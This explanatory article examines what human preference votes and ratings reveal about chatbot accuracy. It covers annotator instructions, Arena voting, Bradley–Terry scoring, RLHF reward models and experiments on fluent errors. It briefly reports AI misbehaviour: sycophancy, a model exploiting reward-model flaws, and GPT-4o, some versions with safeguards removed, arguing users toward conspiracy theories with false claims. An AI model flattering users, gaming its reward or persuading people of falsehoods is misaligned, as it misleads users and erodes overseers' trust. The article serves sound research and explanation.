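# Accuracy versus fluency in human preferences for chatbot answers, and what preference data can show about truthfulness

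## What is preference data, and what does it record?

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person liked better, or of how highly a person rated a single answer. Companies that build or test chatbots collect millions of these records to rank models and to train models to give answers that people like. Usually nobody checks the facts in the answers before recording the preference. People respond to confidence, length and polish as well as to truth, so it is unclear how much the records show about a model's accuracy.

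Take a question that people really put to chatbots: how many r's are there in "strawberry"? Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found 205 near-identical copies of it in a set of 135,634 votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Suppose one model answers "Three." The other writes: "Great question! Let's go through it part by part. *Straw* has one r and *berry* has one r, so *strawberry* has **two** r's in total." (Both answers are inventions.)

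The short answer, "Three," is right. The long one is friendlier and shows its working, but the working is wrong because *berry* has two r's. Suppose a visitor reads both and clicks on the long one. The data record only that the second answer won. The visitor may have miscounted too, may have taken the step-by-step layout as a sign of care without counting, or may have known the answer was three and still preferred the long reply's tone. The record would be the same in each case. A click on "Three" would be just as hard to interpret, since some people simply like short answers. Anyone can check this answer by looking at the word, but a reader who asks about a drug interaction or a tax rule has no such easy check.

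### Accuracy, honesty and polish

Accuracy, which many papers call factuality, is the extent to which the factual claims in an answer are true. Truthfulness is a model's tendency to give accurate claims and avoid asserting false ones. Honesty is a model's tendency to give answers that its own information supports, including "I don't know" when it lacks the information to answer.

Accuracy, honesty and a tendency to be truthful do not always occur together. If a user asks for the birth year of an obscure composer, a model with no information about it may guess 1847 and happen to be right. The claim is accurate, but the model was not honest, because it presented a guess as a fact, and one correct guess is poor evidence of a tendency to be truthful. A model that replies "I don't know" is honest and has made no claim about the composer that could be true or false. An honest model can also be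 wrong. For example, a model whose training text all predates 2006 will call Pluto the ninth planet, because its information supports that answer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they measured truthfulness instead of honesty. To measure honesty, they would have had to compare a model's answer with its "belief" about the correct answer, and they had no way to read that belief. To measure truthfulness, they counted made-up details in tasks where the answer should draw only on a text the user supplies, and they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They noted that this captures only a small part of what truthfulness means.

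Fluency is how smoothly and naturally an answer reads, whatever its content. Style covers all the surface features of an answer, including fluency, length, layout, the number of citations, and assertiveness, which is how confidently the answer states its claims. The two-r's answer is fluent and assertive but false, while an answer written in broken sentences and hedged at every step can still be correct.

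Style is a legitimate part of judging an answer. OpenAI's written guidance to its annotators counted clear language and avoiding long or rambling answers as forms of helpfulness. An annotator who marks down a correct reply because it is muddled is following instructions in that respect.

The detection rate is the share of readers who notice an error in an answer. A stated preference is what people say they want from an answer, as opposed to what they choose when shown two. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate.

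### Who judges, and with what instructions

Much of the preference data used to train models comes from paid annotators who compare answers to the same prompt (the user's question or request). For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that focused largely on sensitive content and on how closely candidates' rankings matched the researchers' own. The contractors judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, aims that can conflict. When they produced training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. For the final evaluations, it had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, though a much more helpful answer could still beat a slightly more truthful one if the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The same annotator could therefore follow the instructions correctly and record opposite preferences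 between the same two answers in the two phases.

Anthropic gave its annotators more latitude, letting them rely largely on their own idea of helpfulness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They decided which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing, and did not directly test how well they judged answers. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

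Some later projects come closer to checking accuracy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an annotated set of paired answers, came with guidance to judge the "substance" of a response. For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair independently. The organisers encouraged them to search the internet, for example to verify claims, and barred them from using language models. Because searching was only encouraged, there is no guarantee that anyone looked up a particular claim. The organisers also averaged only the three scores that agreed best, so in a group of four or five, the average could exclude the score of a lone annotator who had looked up a claim and found it false.

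Other projects ask for ratings on a scale, sometimes with a separate score for each quality. In *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000 annotators and also scored correctness separately from helpfulness and coherence. With separate scores, the two-r's answer could get a 4 for coherence and a 0 for correctness, whereas a single vote would combine the two. But the correctness score is still an annotator's opinion, and an annotator who misses the error will give the answer a 4 for correctness too.

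Many chat products also put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The ratings come only from users who choose to click. These users usually see one answer, with nothing to compare it to, and get little or no instruction on how to rate it. They may be reacting to a fact, to the tone, or to the relief of having a task done. But they needed the answer themselves, which paid annotators almost never do.

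Public voting on Arena shares that last feature. The site, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, took its present name in January 2026. By the end of June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes in total. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described how a vote works in *Chatbot Arena*, and the core procedure has not changed. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast after that do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The next prompt goes to a new pair of models.

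Arena's voters get no marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues left one out because they thought it would be hard to get a large and varied public to apply the same rubric, and easier to ask each person which answer is better. Arena's *How It Works* advises voters to choose the answer that "best fits your needs". Checking facts is up to the voter. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has since September 2025 removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. This filter catches people who click at random but does not remove sincere votes for false answers. Arena has handled factual accuracy separately, in a ranking it launched in July 2026.

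Every voting button except "both are bad" records only how the two answers compare. If two models both miscount the r's in a word and the voter prefers the more charming answer, that answer is recorded as the winner even though it is wrong.

### From choices to scores

A pile of choices becomes useful once it yields scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a number r and ties the gap between two numbers to the chance that one beats the other:

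P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the two-r's answer scores 1.5 and "Three." scores 0.5. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. It predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose the wrong answer. The chance would be 0.5 if the scores were equal and 0.88 if the gap were 2. Adding ten to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

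In practice, analysts work backwards from the choices to find the scores that make those choices most likely. If 73 of 100 people chose A, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, which is about 1. When there are hundreds of competitors, and most pairs have been compared only a few times or never, a computer fits all the scores at once.

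Each competitor has one r, which reflects everything that affects people's choices. Correctness and a tidy layout can each raise r, and the formula has no separate term for truth.

### From scores to a trained model or a leaderboard

In training, the comparison is between individual answers. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues describe it in three steps.

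1. Annotators write good answers to a range of prompts, and an existing language model (GPT-3, in their case) learns to imitate them. They used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. The new model produces several answers to each of a further set of prompts, about 33,000 of them, and annotators rank the answers. The team showed between four and nine at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model then learns to predict the rankings: it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the r of the formula.
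3. The language model answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model. For each pair, the training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, the penalty is about 0.31; if it scores it one point below, the penalty is about 1.31. Reducing the average penalty over many thousands of pairs trains the reward model to give high scores to whatever the preferred answers have in common. The annotators had also ticked a yes-or-no box for "hallucination", meaning made-up information, but the penalty used only the comparisons.

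In the third step, rewards come from the reward model's estimate of what the annotators would have liked, not from human judgments of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward to limit how far the language model could exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty grows as the language model drifts from its first-step version.

A leaderboard compares whole models, and r summarizes how a model has fared across all the prompts voters submitted. When LMArena published Arena-Rank, the software behind its rankings, it included a minimal example that builds a leaderboard from three columns of data: the two models and the winner. The basic calculation does not use the text of the questions or answers. Arena's fuller versions add some information about the answers, mainly for style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much of a vote is explained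 by length and formatting and removes that part from the ranking.

The scores are estimates, so each has a confidence interval. According to Arena's description of its ranking method, it publishes a plain rank for each model and a "rank spread", the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. To find a model's best position, Arena counts the other models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest plausible score, then adds one.

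The published numbers look like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so one unit of r equals about 174 points. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. The top two had ratings of 1,527 and 1,520. On the chess scale, a 7-point lead means voters would pick the leader over the runner-up about 51 times in 100.

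Arena also passes some of its voters' feedback to the companies that build the models, to help them improve the next ones. A vote for the two-r's answer can therefore raise one model's rank and help train another.

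## Do people choose a wrong answer when they know it is wrong?

A visitor who votes for the two-r's answer may have missed the mistake. To find out whether people care about accuracy when they can see it, researchers have to point out the errors before asking people to choose. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) did this in *Fool Me, Fool Me* with 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. About 70% of the time, workers preferred a confident answer labeled false in the instructions to one in which ChatGPT admitted it might not know.

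That finding supports only a limited conclusion, because the only alternative to the false answer was one that gave no information. Later studies offered a true answer as informative as the false one, and people mostly favoured the true answer once they had been given a reason to. However, nobody seems to have run the exact test that would settle the question.

### Four experiments with the errors pointed out

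Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues used answers prepared in advance with ChatGPT 3.5. The model is long out of date, but this matters little because the experiments tested the readers. Each experiment used a different group of US workers. Each worker saw five pairs of answers and earned $0.50 for about three minutes' work.

In experiment A, workers picked which of two identically worded answers they preferred. One was plain. In the other, the researchers had bolded and underlined true statements, greyed and crossed out false ones, and left opinions unmarked.

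Experiment B used the same kind of pair and added a test. After workers chose a version, the other disappeared, and they had to say whether a particular sentence in the version they had chosen was true, false or not a factual claim. Workers who answered incorrectly had to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

Experiment C covered recent events that ChatGPT had no information about. The instructions explained that ChatGPT admits it may not know the answer in one exchange and gives false information in the other. Experiment D combined this kind of pair of exchanges with a true-or-false test like the one in Experiment B.

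| Experiment | Workers | Options | Test afterwards | Choices for the unmarked or false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | Errors marked, or the same text unmarked | No | 223 of 370 (60%) |
| B | 75 | Errors marked, or the same text unmarked | Yes | 192 of 375 (51%) |
| C | 71 | Admission of ignorance, or confident falsehood | No | 247 of 355 (70%) |
| D | 80 | Admission of ignorance, or confident falsehood | Yes | 273 of 400 (68%) |

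With the test, the preference for the unmarked version almost disappeared. That makes sense, because the marks revealed the answer and could save a worker the wait. The test barely changed the preference for confident falsehoods.

The researchers also had a newer version of ChatGPT play each worker, using the worker's age, gender and education. It picked the admission of ignorance 71% of the time in C and 87% in D. The real workers picked it 30% and 32% of the time, so a simulated panel would have given the opposite result.

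### What the workers were really choosing between

Experiments A and B provide little evidence about whether people prefer falsehoods, because both versions contained the same false statements. Workers who picked the plain version were choosing a clean page over one full of crossed-out grey text. In their comments, workers said that the marked version was more useful for checking facts and the plain one was neater. Anyone who had just read the marked version also already knew which statements were false, so they could choose the plain one without losing that information.

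Experiments C and D come closer to the question, but the honest answer in those pairs was useless. If someone asks who won an election last week, neither "I may not know about that" nor a wrong name helps them. The wrong name also does harm if they believe it, so anyone who needed the answer would have good reason to prefer the admission. But the workers hadn't asked the questions and weren't going to act on the answers. Some of them may have been judging which reply looked more like what a chatbot is supposed to produce, since the instruction to pick the response they preferred allowed for this.

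Some workers may also not have taken in the instructions. In B, workers who had chosen the marked version got the test question wrong 47 times out of 183, even though the marking was still on the screen. In D, workers who had chosen the false answer got the question wrong 41 times out of 273.

Inattention alone doesn't explain the result in D, though. Someone guessing between true and false is right half the time, so the 41 wrong replies from people who chose the false answer suggest that about 82 of those choices came from people who didn't know. The 10 wrong replies from people who chose the honest answer suggest about 20 such choices. Excluding both groups, people still chose the false answer 191 times to 107, or 64% of the time.

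Another weakness is that the researchers' statistical tests treated each worker's five choices as independent evidence, but a worker who likes tidy pages will probably like them five times in a row. In the worst case, every worker makes the same choice each time and should count only once, which cuts the test statistic to a fifth. The majorities in C and D would still be statistically significant, since splits that lopsided would turn up about one time in a thousand if people had no preference. The majority in A would not be, because a split like that would turn up about 8 times in 100. Even mild consistency within workers would make the fall from 60% in A to 51% in B statistically insignificant.

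Some of the published tables also contain errors. The gender table for experiment C has 247 choices in the row for admitting ignorance and 108 in the row for the falsehood, the reverse of the figures in the text. The labels are probably swapped, because the falsehood is the more popular choice in the abstract, the results section and the comparison with simulated workers. But the finding depends on which label is right, so it would be good to see the raw data. Experiment D had 400 choices, but its gender table adds up to 405 and its education table to 404.

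The education figures for D are odd. Workers with graduate degrees chose the honest answer 84% of the time and those with only a high school education 90% of the time, but those with bachelor's degrees chose it 24% of the time. There is no obvious reason why the most and least educated workers would agree with each other but not with those in between. The high school group made only ten choices, which came from two people, and the graduate group made 44, from about nine people. The pattern could come from a few workers who each stuck to one kind of answer, or from a mistake in the data.

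The majorities in C and D are probably real for these workers and these pairs, but the 70% figure is not a general measure of how often people prefer falsehoods.

### Tests with a useful true answer

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but a later study also found that people dislike empty answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans each rate 18 answers to questions from TruthfulQA. Some answers were true, and others were false answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to resemble the true ones. Most participants' sets also included a few refusals. Nobody told the participants which answers were false.

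Participants were most satisfied with true answers. False answers scored about three quarters of a point lower on a five-point satisfaction scale, and refusals scored by far the lowest, with a bare "I'm unable to answer that question" at about 1.2. Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, at about 3.1 against 3.9. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so on average they were unsure about the false answers and didn't know they were wrong. It is reasonable to be more satisfied with an answer that might be right than with no answer.

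Giving a reason for a refusal, such as a lack of relevant information, raised its score from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 answers were refusals. With four refusals, the reason made no reliable difference. Participants rated the system as a whole about the same whether or not it had refused questions. People who mark down each refusal may therefore still be content with a chatbot that sometimes refuses, and ratings of single answers would not show this.

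A general warning affects people's reactions less than pointing out a particular error does. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an earlier experiment on made-up answers, a warning led people to click "dislike" more often but barely changed how often they clicked "like" or "share".

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, revealed which answers were wrong. They showed each of 5,151 Americans one exchange with a chatbot, about caring for a snake plant, a school physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The right and wrong versions were similar in length and layout. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

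At first, people failed to notice errors and trusted the chatbot almost equally whether its answer was right or wrong. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the gap in trust grew from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to nearly two standard deviations. Among people who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by about half a point if it was right.

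So people do mind being given a wrong answer once they find out. But the participants were rating a chatbot rather than choosing between two answers, and the follow-up question began by reminding them whether the response had been correct. Few people would want to say they trusted the chatbot just as much after that reminder, so the drop in trust may partly reflect what participants thought the researchers expected.

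A study of medical advice in Bangalore comes closest to offering people a choice between two useful answers. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 people on a large campus pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but only one gave the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend. The other gave a treatment that is common in India but goes against the guidelines, such as antibiotics for the cold. The researchers asked people which chatbot's advice they would accept.

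Of the 100 people, 54 mostly chose the chatbot that went against the guidelines, which is too close to half to count as a majority preference. Many of them complained that being told to rest felt like getting no treatment, which is similar to how people complain about refusals. "Action is better than doing nothing," one said. Only two of the 100 said they chose the guideline advice because antibiotics are unsuitable for viral infections. Most of those who chose the antibiotics evidently didn't know their choice was wrong.

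The researchers then showed a second group of 100 people the same conversations with a short explanation added to the guideline advice. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. This time 85 mostly chose the guideline advice. The share who chose the worse advice for all three illnesses fell from 23% to 2%.

These were different people, recruited by convenience in one place. The explanation also made the better answer longer, and the length alone may have impressed some of them. Some were not persuaded, including one participant who insisted from personal experience that antibiotics never have side effects. Still, the shift is large, and it came from giving people a reason to think that one of the two treatments was wrong.

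These studies suggest that people often choose a falsehood over an empty answer, even when they have been warned about the falsehood. The studies don't show people choosing a known falsehood over an equally useful truth. To test that directly, researchers would have to give the same person two answers of equal length and polish, say which one is false, and ask the person to choose.

### What people say they want

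After making their choices, the workers in *Fool Me, Fool Me* rated statements from 1 to 5. In experiment D, they gave an average of 4.8 to the statement that it is important for ChatGPT to provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it is important for it to provide information even if that information is incorrect. Yet they had chosen the incorrect information 68% of the time. Workers in experiments C and D also commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance.

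Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then eat junk food. That may be right, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Workers in C rated the same two statements 4.11 and 3.17, a far weaker commitment to accuracy than in D, yet the two groups chose the falsehood almost equally often. Workers in A gave 3.81 to the statement that ChatGPT should mark true and false sentences and 3.74 to the contradictory statement that they would rather it did no marking. Some workers seem to have agreed with any statement they were shown, and it is easy to agree that accuracy is important.

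Asking people to describe what they want in their own words avoids this problem. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 such descriptions from PRISM, a dataset that covers people in 75 countries. The survey asked participants to write two to five sentences as if they were instructing a language model how to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the descriptions, and a helpful and friendly manner, the next most common request, in 23%.

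The 49% figure probably underestimates how many people care about truth, because the descriptions averaged about 40 words and people often leave out what they take for granted. The exact percentages also depend on the coding, since two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately.

People also meant different things by truth. Most just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Others wanted claims with sources, the consensus of experts, or every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves. A few wanted unpopular views or views they thought were being censored. A chatbot that follows expert consensus on a disputed subject would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

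People quite often asked for the chatbot to admit uncertainty. One wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up." Yet the workers in C and D rejected answers that admitted uncertainty about 70% of the time. Those workers were different people, and they were comparing two specific answers rather than writing a general rule. Someone may sincerely want a chatbot to admit ignorance and still be disappointed each time it does.

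Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 contained factual claims, and in 9 of those the chatbot made at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title credited to a real author.

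In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. These choices don't show that the users were willing to accept falsehoods, because nobody had pointed out the mistakes and users weren't always aware of them. What users already knew or believed strongly affected how they responded to the model. One expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up, and another user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

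With only 12 cases, the error rate in conversations like these could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%, and the models were older than today's. The sample is mainly a reminder that a large share of what people ask chatbots has no factual answer, so voting for the more pleasant reply in those conversations doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

### When it makes sense to accept an imperfect answer

Outside experiments, people rarely know that a particular answer is false, but they often know that the chatbot makes mistakes. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 81% said they had come across false or inaccurate answers in the past month. Only 14 people said they always checked what a chatbot told them, and 39 said they never did.

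People who get their news from chatbots describe knowingly accepting less accuracy for convenience. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reported on two sets of interviews. All 20 people interviewed by a Northwestern University team said they preferred asking an AI system to going straight to a news publisher. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said the interviewees knew the answers weren't perfect but found them convenient enough to accept that for most purposes. The 53 people interviewed by the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation liked being able to tailor the information to what they wanted to know. Interviewees also liked asking follow-up questions and avoiding ads and paywalls.

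Both samples are too small to show how common this attitude is. But accepting some wrong answers to save time can be sensible. Suppose that asking a chatbot saves five minutes compared with finding and reading an article, and that a wrong answer takes an hour to fix. The chatbot then saves time overall as long as fewer than one answer in 12 is wrong. If a wrong answer takes a full working day to fix, the limit is about one in 100. If it could lead someone to take five times the right dose of a drug, saving five minutes doesn't justify skipping the check.

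People seem to care more about accuracy when the stakes are higher. The Northwestern interviewees used chatbots to get an overview of a topic and went to established news outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday matters like recipes and 42% for role-play and games.

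Readers have to guess how often a chatbot is wrong, and some of their methods are poor. According to CJR, some interviewees scanned the citations and trusted answers that cited names like CNN, often without clicking through to see whether CNN had said what the chatbot claimed. Chatbots can also sound certain about wrong answers and hesitant about right ones, so a reader who accepts a small overall risk of error may still not know which answers to check.

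The same reasoning applies to a guess. If a chatbot isn't sure which of two museums is open on Mondays, its best guess may be more useful than "I don't know" because it might be right, provided that the chatbot says it is guessing and a wasted trip wouldn't matter much. This is a fair defence of the people who rated false answers above refusals without knowing the answers were false. It doesn't cover the choices in experiments C and D, where participants had already been told in the instructions that the confident answer was wrong.

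## Can readers tell that a polished answer is wrong?

When nobody points out the errors, readers who don't know the subject are only slightly better than chance at telling a chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones. A chatty manner makes false information more believable, and a longer explanation makes an answer seem more likely to be right even when it isn't. But most of the evidence comes from people rating a single answer, and voters may notice different things because they see two.

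### Fluent errors and blunt facts

In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands used fluent and non-fluent chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings*, each with and without factual errors. Participants had to pass a quiz to take part, so they should have had a fair chance of spotting the mistakes. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

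A tie in ratings between a fluent, wrong chatbot and a curt, correct one doesn't show that readers missed the errors. Suppose the curt chatbot gets 5 points out of 7, fluency adds a point, and readers who notice errors take a point off. The fluent chatbot then also gets 5, even though everyone noticed its errors. The two would also tie if readers cared about neither fluency nor errors. To find out whether readers noticed the errors, you would compare the ratings of fluent conversations with and without errors. The tie still makes it hard to infer accuracy from a rating, because a chatbot that is right and one that is wrong can get the same score.

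Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested whether a chatty manner makes misinformation more believable. They asked 477 people to help test what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, one version of the assistant remembered details, made small talk and typed its answers gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies.

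People who got the chatty version found the false information more credible. It included a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy, Liao told McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Liao and Sundar think chattiness had this effect because it keeps people from thinking of machines as they normally do, as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

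People who found the ginger claim more credible didn't necessarily believe it. They may have gone from finding it ridiculous to finding it merely doubtful. The experiment also can't show whether the chatty manner made people worse at telling true from false, because everyone got false information. A chatty manner may raise trust in correct health advice by just as much, which would be good.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, by contrast, gave people a difficult quiz in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its made-up answers. Politeness and small talk are different, so the two results may both be right, but this one suggests that not every pleasant manner makes people gullible.

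### How well readers separate right from wrong

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether 301 people in the United States could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, along with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from very low to very high. The models got between 50% and 63% of them right, so participants saw both right and wrong answers.

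The researchers paired every right answer a reader saw with every wrong one, and scored the reader by the share of pairs in which they gave the right answer a higher chance of being correct. Someone who guesses will score about half, and someone who can always tell which answer is right will score 100%.

Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%. On the same test, the probabilities that the models assigned to their possible answers ranked the right answer higher in 75% to 78% of pairs. Users normally don't see these probabilities, so most of the useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong didn't reach them.

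In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. The longer the explanation, the more confident readers were that the answer was right. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word statements, which is not a reliable difference.

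One of the exam questions shows why an explanation may not help. Two carts collide and stick together, and the task is to say what they have in common immediately afterwards. One short explanation gave the right answer, velocity, but justified it with the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions (momentum is). That error would make a reader who knows physics suspicious of a correct answer, while a reader who doesn't would find the explanation as convincing as any other.

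Readers also answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

These questions were hard for people without specialist knowledge, and the researchers told those who got trivia questions not to look anything up, so readers had little except the text to judge by. The experiment therefore shows how well people can judge an answer from its text alone, and provides little evidence about what a knowledgeable or well-equipped reader could do. Still, people often ask chatbots questions because they don't know the answer, so the conditions aren't that unusual.

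Seeing a model's answer can make people both more accurate and more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 people in which one group first answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer and how confident the model was. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their average confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so their overconfidence grew from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

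Deliberately wrong AI advice can make people more confident in their answers. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, as Gábor Hajdú reported in PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* in July 2026. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With systematically wrong AI advice, they gave a third as many correct answers and were more than twice as sure of being right. The drop in accuracy isn't surprising, because few people remember such details and following the advice led to wrong answers. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who follow a tip about something they can't remember ought to stay unsure.

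People do notice some errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were either genuine or contained a minor or a major fabrication. On average, people rated the genuine answers as most accurate, those with minor fabrications as less accurate, and those with major fabrications as least accurate. This effect of error size is a problem for anyone relying on readers to catch mistakes, because most of the errors that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found in real conversations were small and plausible.

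### Readers who know the subject

Programmers can often judge for themselves whether an answer about code is right. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They went through ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence and compared them with the human answers the site listed as accepted. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% too wordy.

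They also asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time. When the researchers asked why they had preferred an incorrect answer, the programmers mentioned how comprehensive and well written it was.

The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of all the comparisons, including those in which ChatGPT was right. Newspaper readers could easily misread these figures as showing that programmers choose wrong answers a third of the time. The programmers preferred the human answer in the other 65%, and on the whole they also rated the human answers as more correct, so knowledge and accuracy had some influence on their choices. The group was also very small, so one unusual person could move either figure by several points.

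The study tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. Current models make far fewer mistakes in code, so the 52% error rate is out of date. It is less clear how the 39% rate at which programmers missed errors has changed, because it depends on readers as well as on the model. The errors that remain in a better model's answers may be harder to spot than the ones these programmers missed.

### Why a trust rating isn't a vote

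Of the experiments so far in this section, only the one with 12 programmers asked people to choose between answers. In the others, people rated how credible, accurate or likely to be right an answer was. Those ratings may not predict which answer people would vote for.

A second answer can reveal an error in the first. Someone who sees only a long, friendly reply that counts two r's in "strawberry" may never think to count them. If "Three." appears next to it, at least one answer must be wrong, so the reader has a reason to check. Side-by-side comparison could therefore make people better at catching errors than the ratings suggest. This works only if the two answers disagree on the point and the reader has some way to tell which is right. If they disagree about a drug dose, the reader would know there is an error but not which number to believe, and might choose the answer that sounds more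 expert.

People also weigh accuracy and fluency differently when they choose between chatbots than when they score them. A *Lord of the Rings* fan might give a fluent, wrong chatbot and a curt, correct one the same score, because each has one strength and one weakness. Asked to pick one, the same fan might choose the correct one every time, or the fluent one, and you can't predict which from the equal scores.

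Trusting an answer is different from acting on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* that researchers often conflate doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone may doubt a chatbot's restaurant recommendation and follow it anyway because little is at stake. Voting for an answer may differ from both trusting it and acting on it, since an Arena visitor can vote for an answer without intending to use it.

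### Does the truth persuade better?

Readers have more chances to notice that a chatbot's claim is false in a longer conversation. If they were good at noticing, a chatbot arguing for a falsehood should be less convincing than one arguing against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

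Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, then rated it again after discussing the theory with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check with web access classified about 91% of the theories as false. The researchers used the same kind of check to estimate how many of the chatbot's claims were false.

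| Experiment | People | Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| 2 | 814 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| 3 | 818 | GPT-4o told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% and 4.0% |

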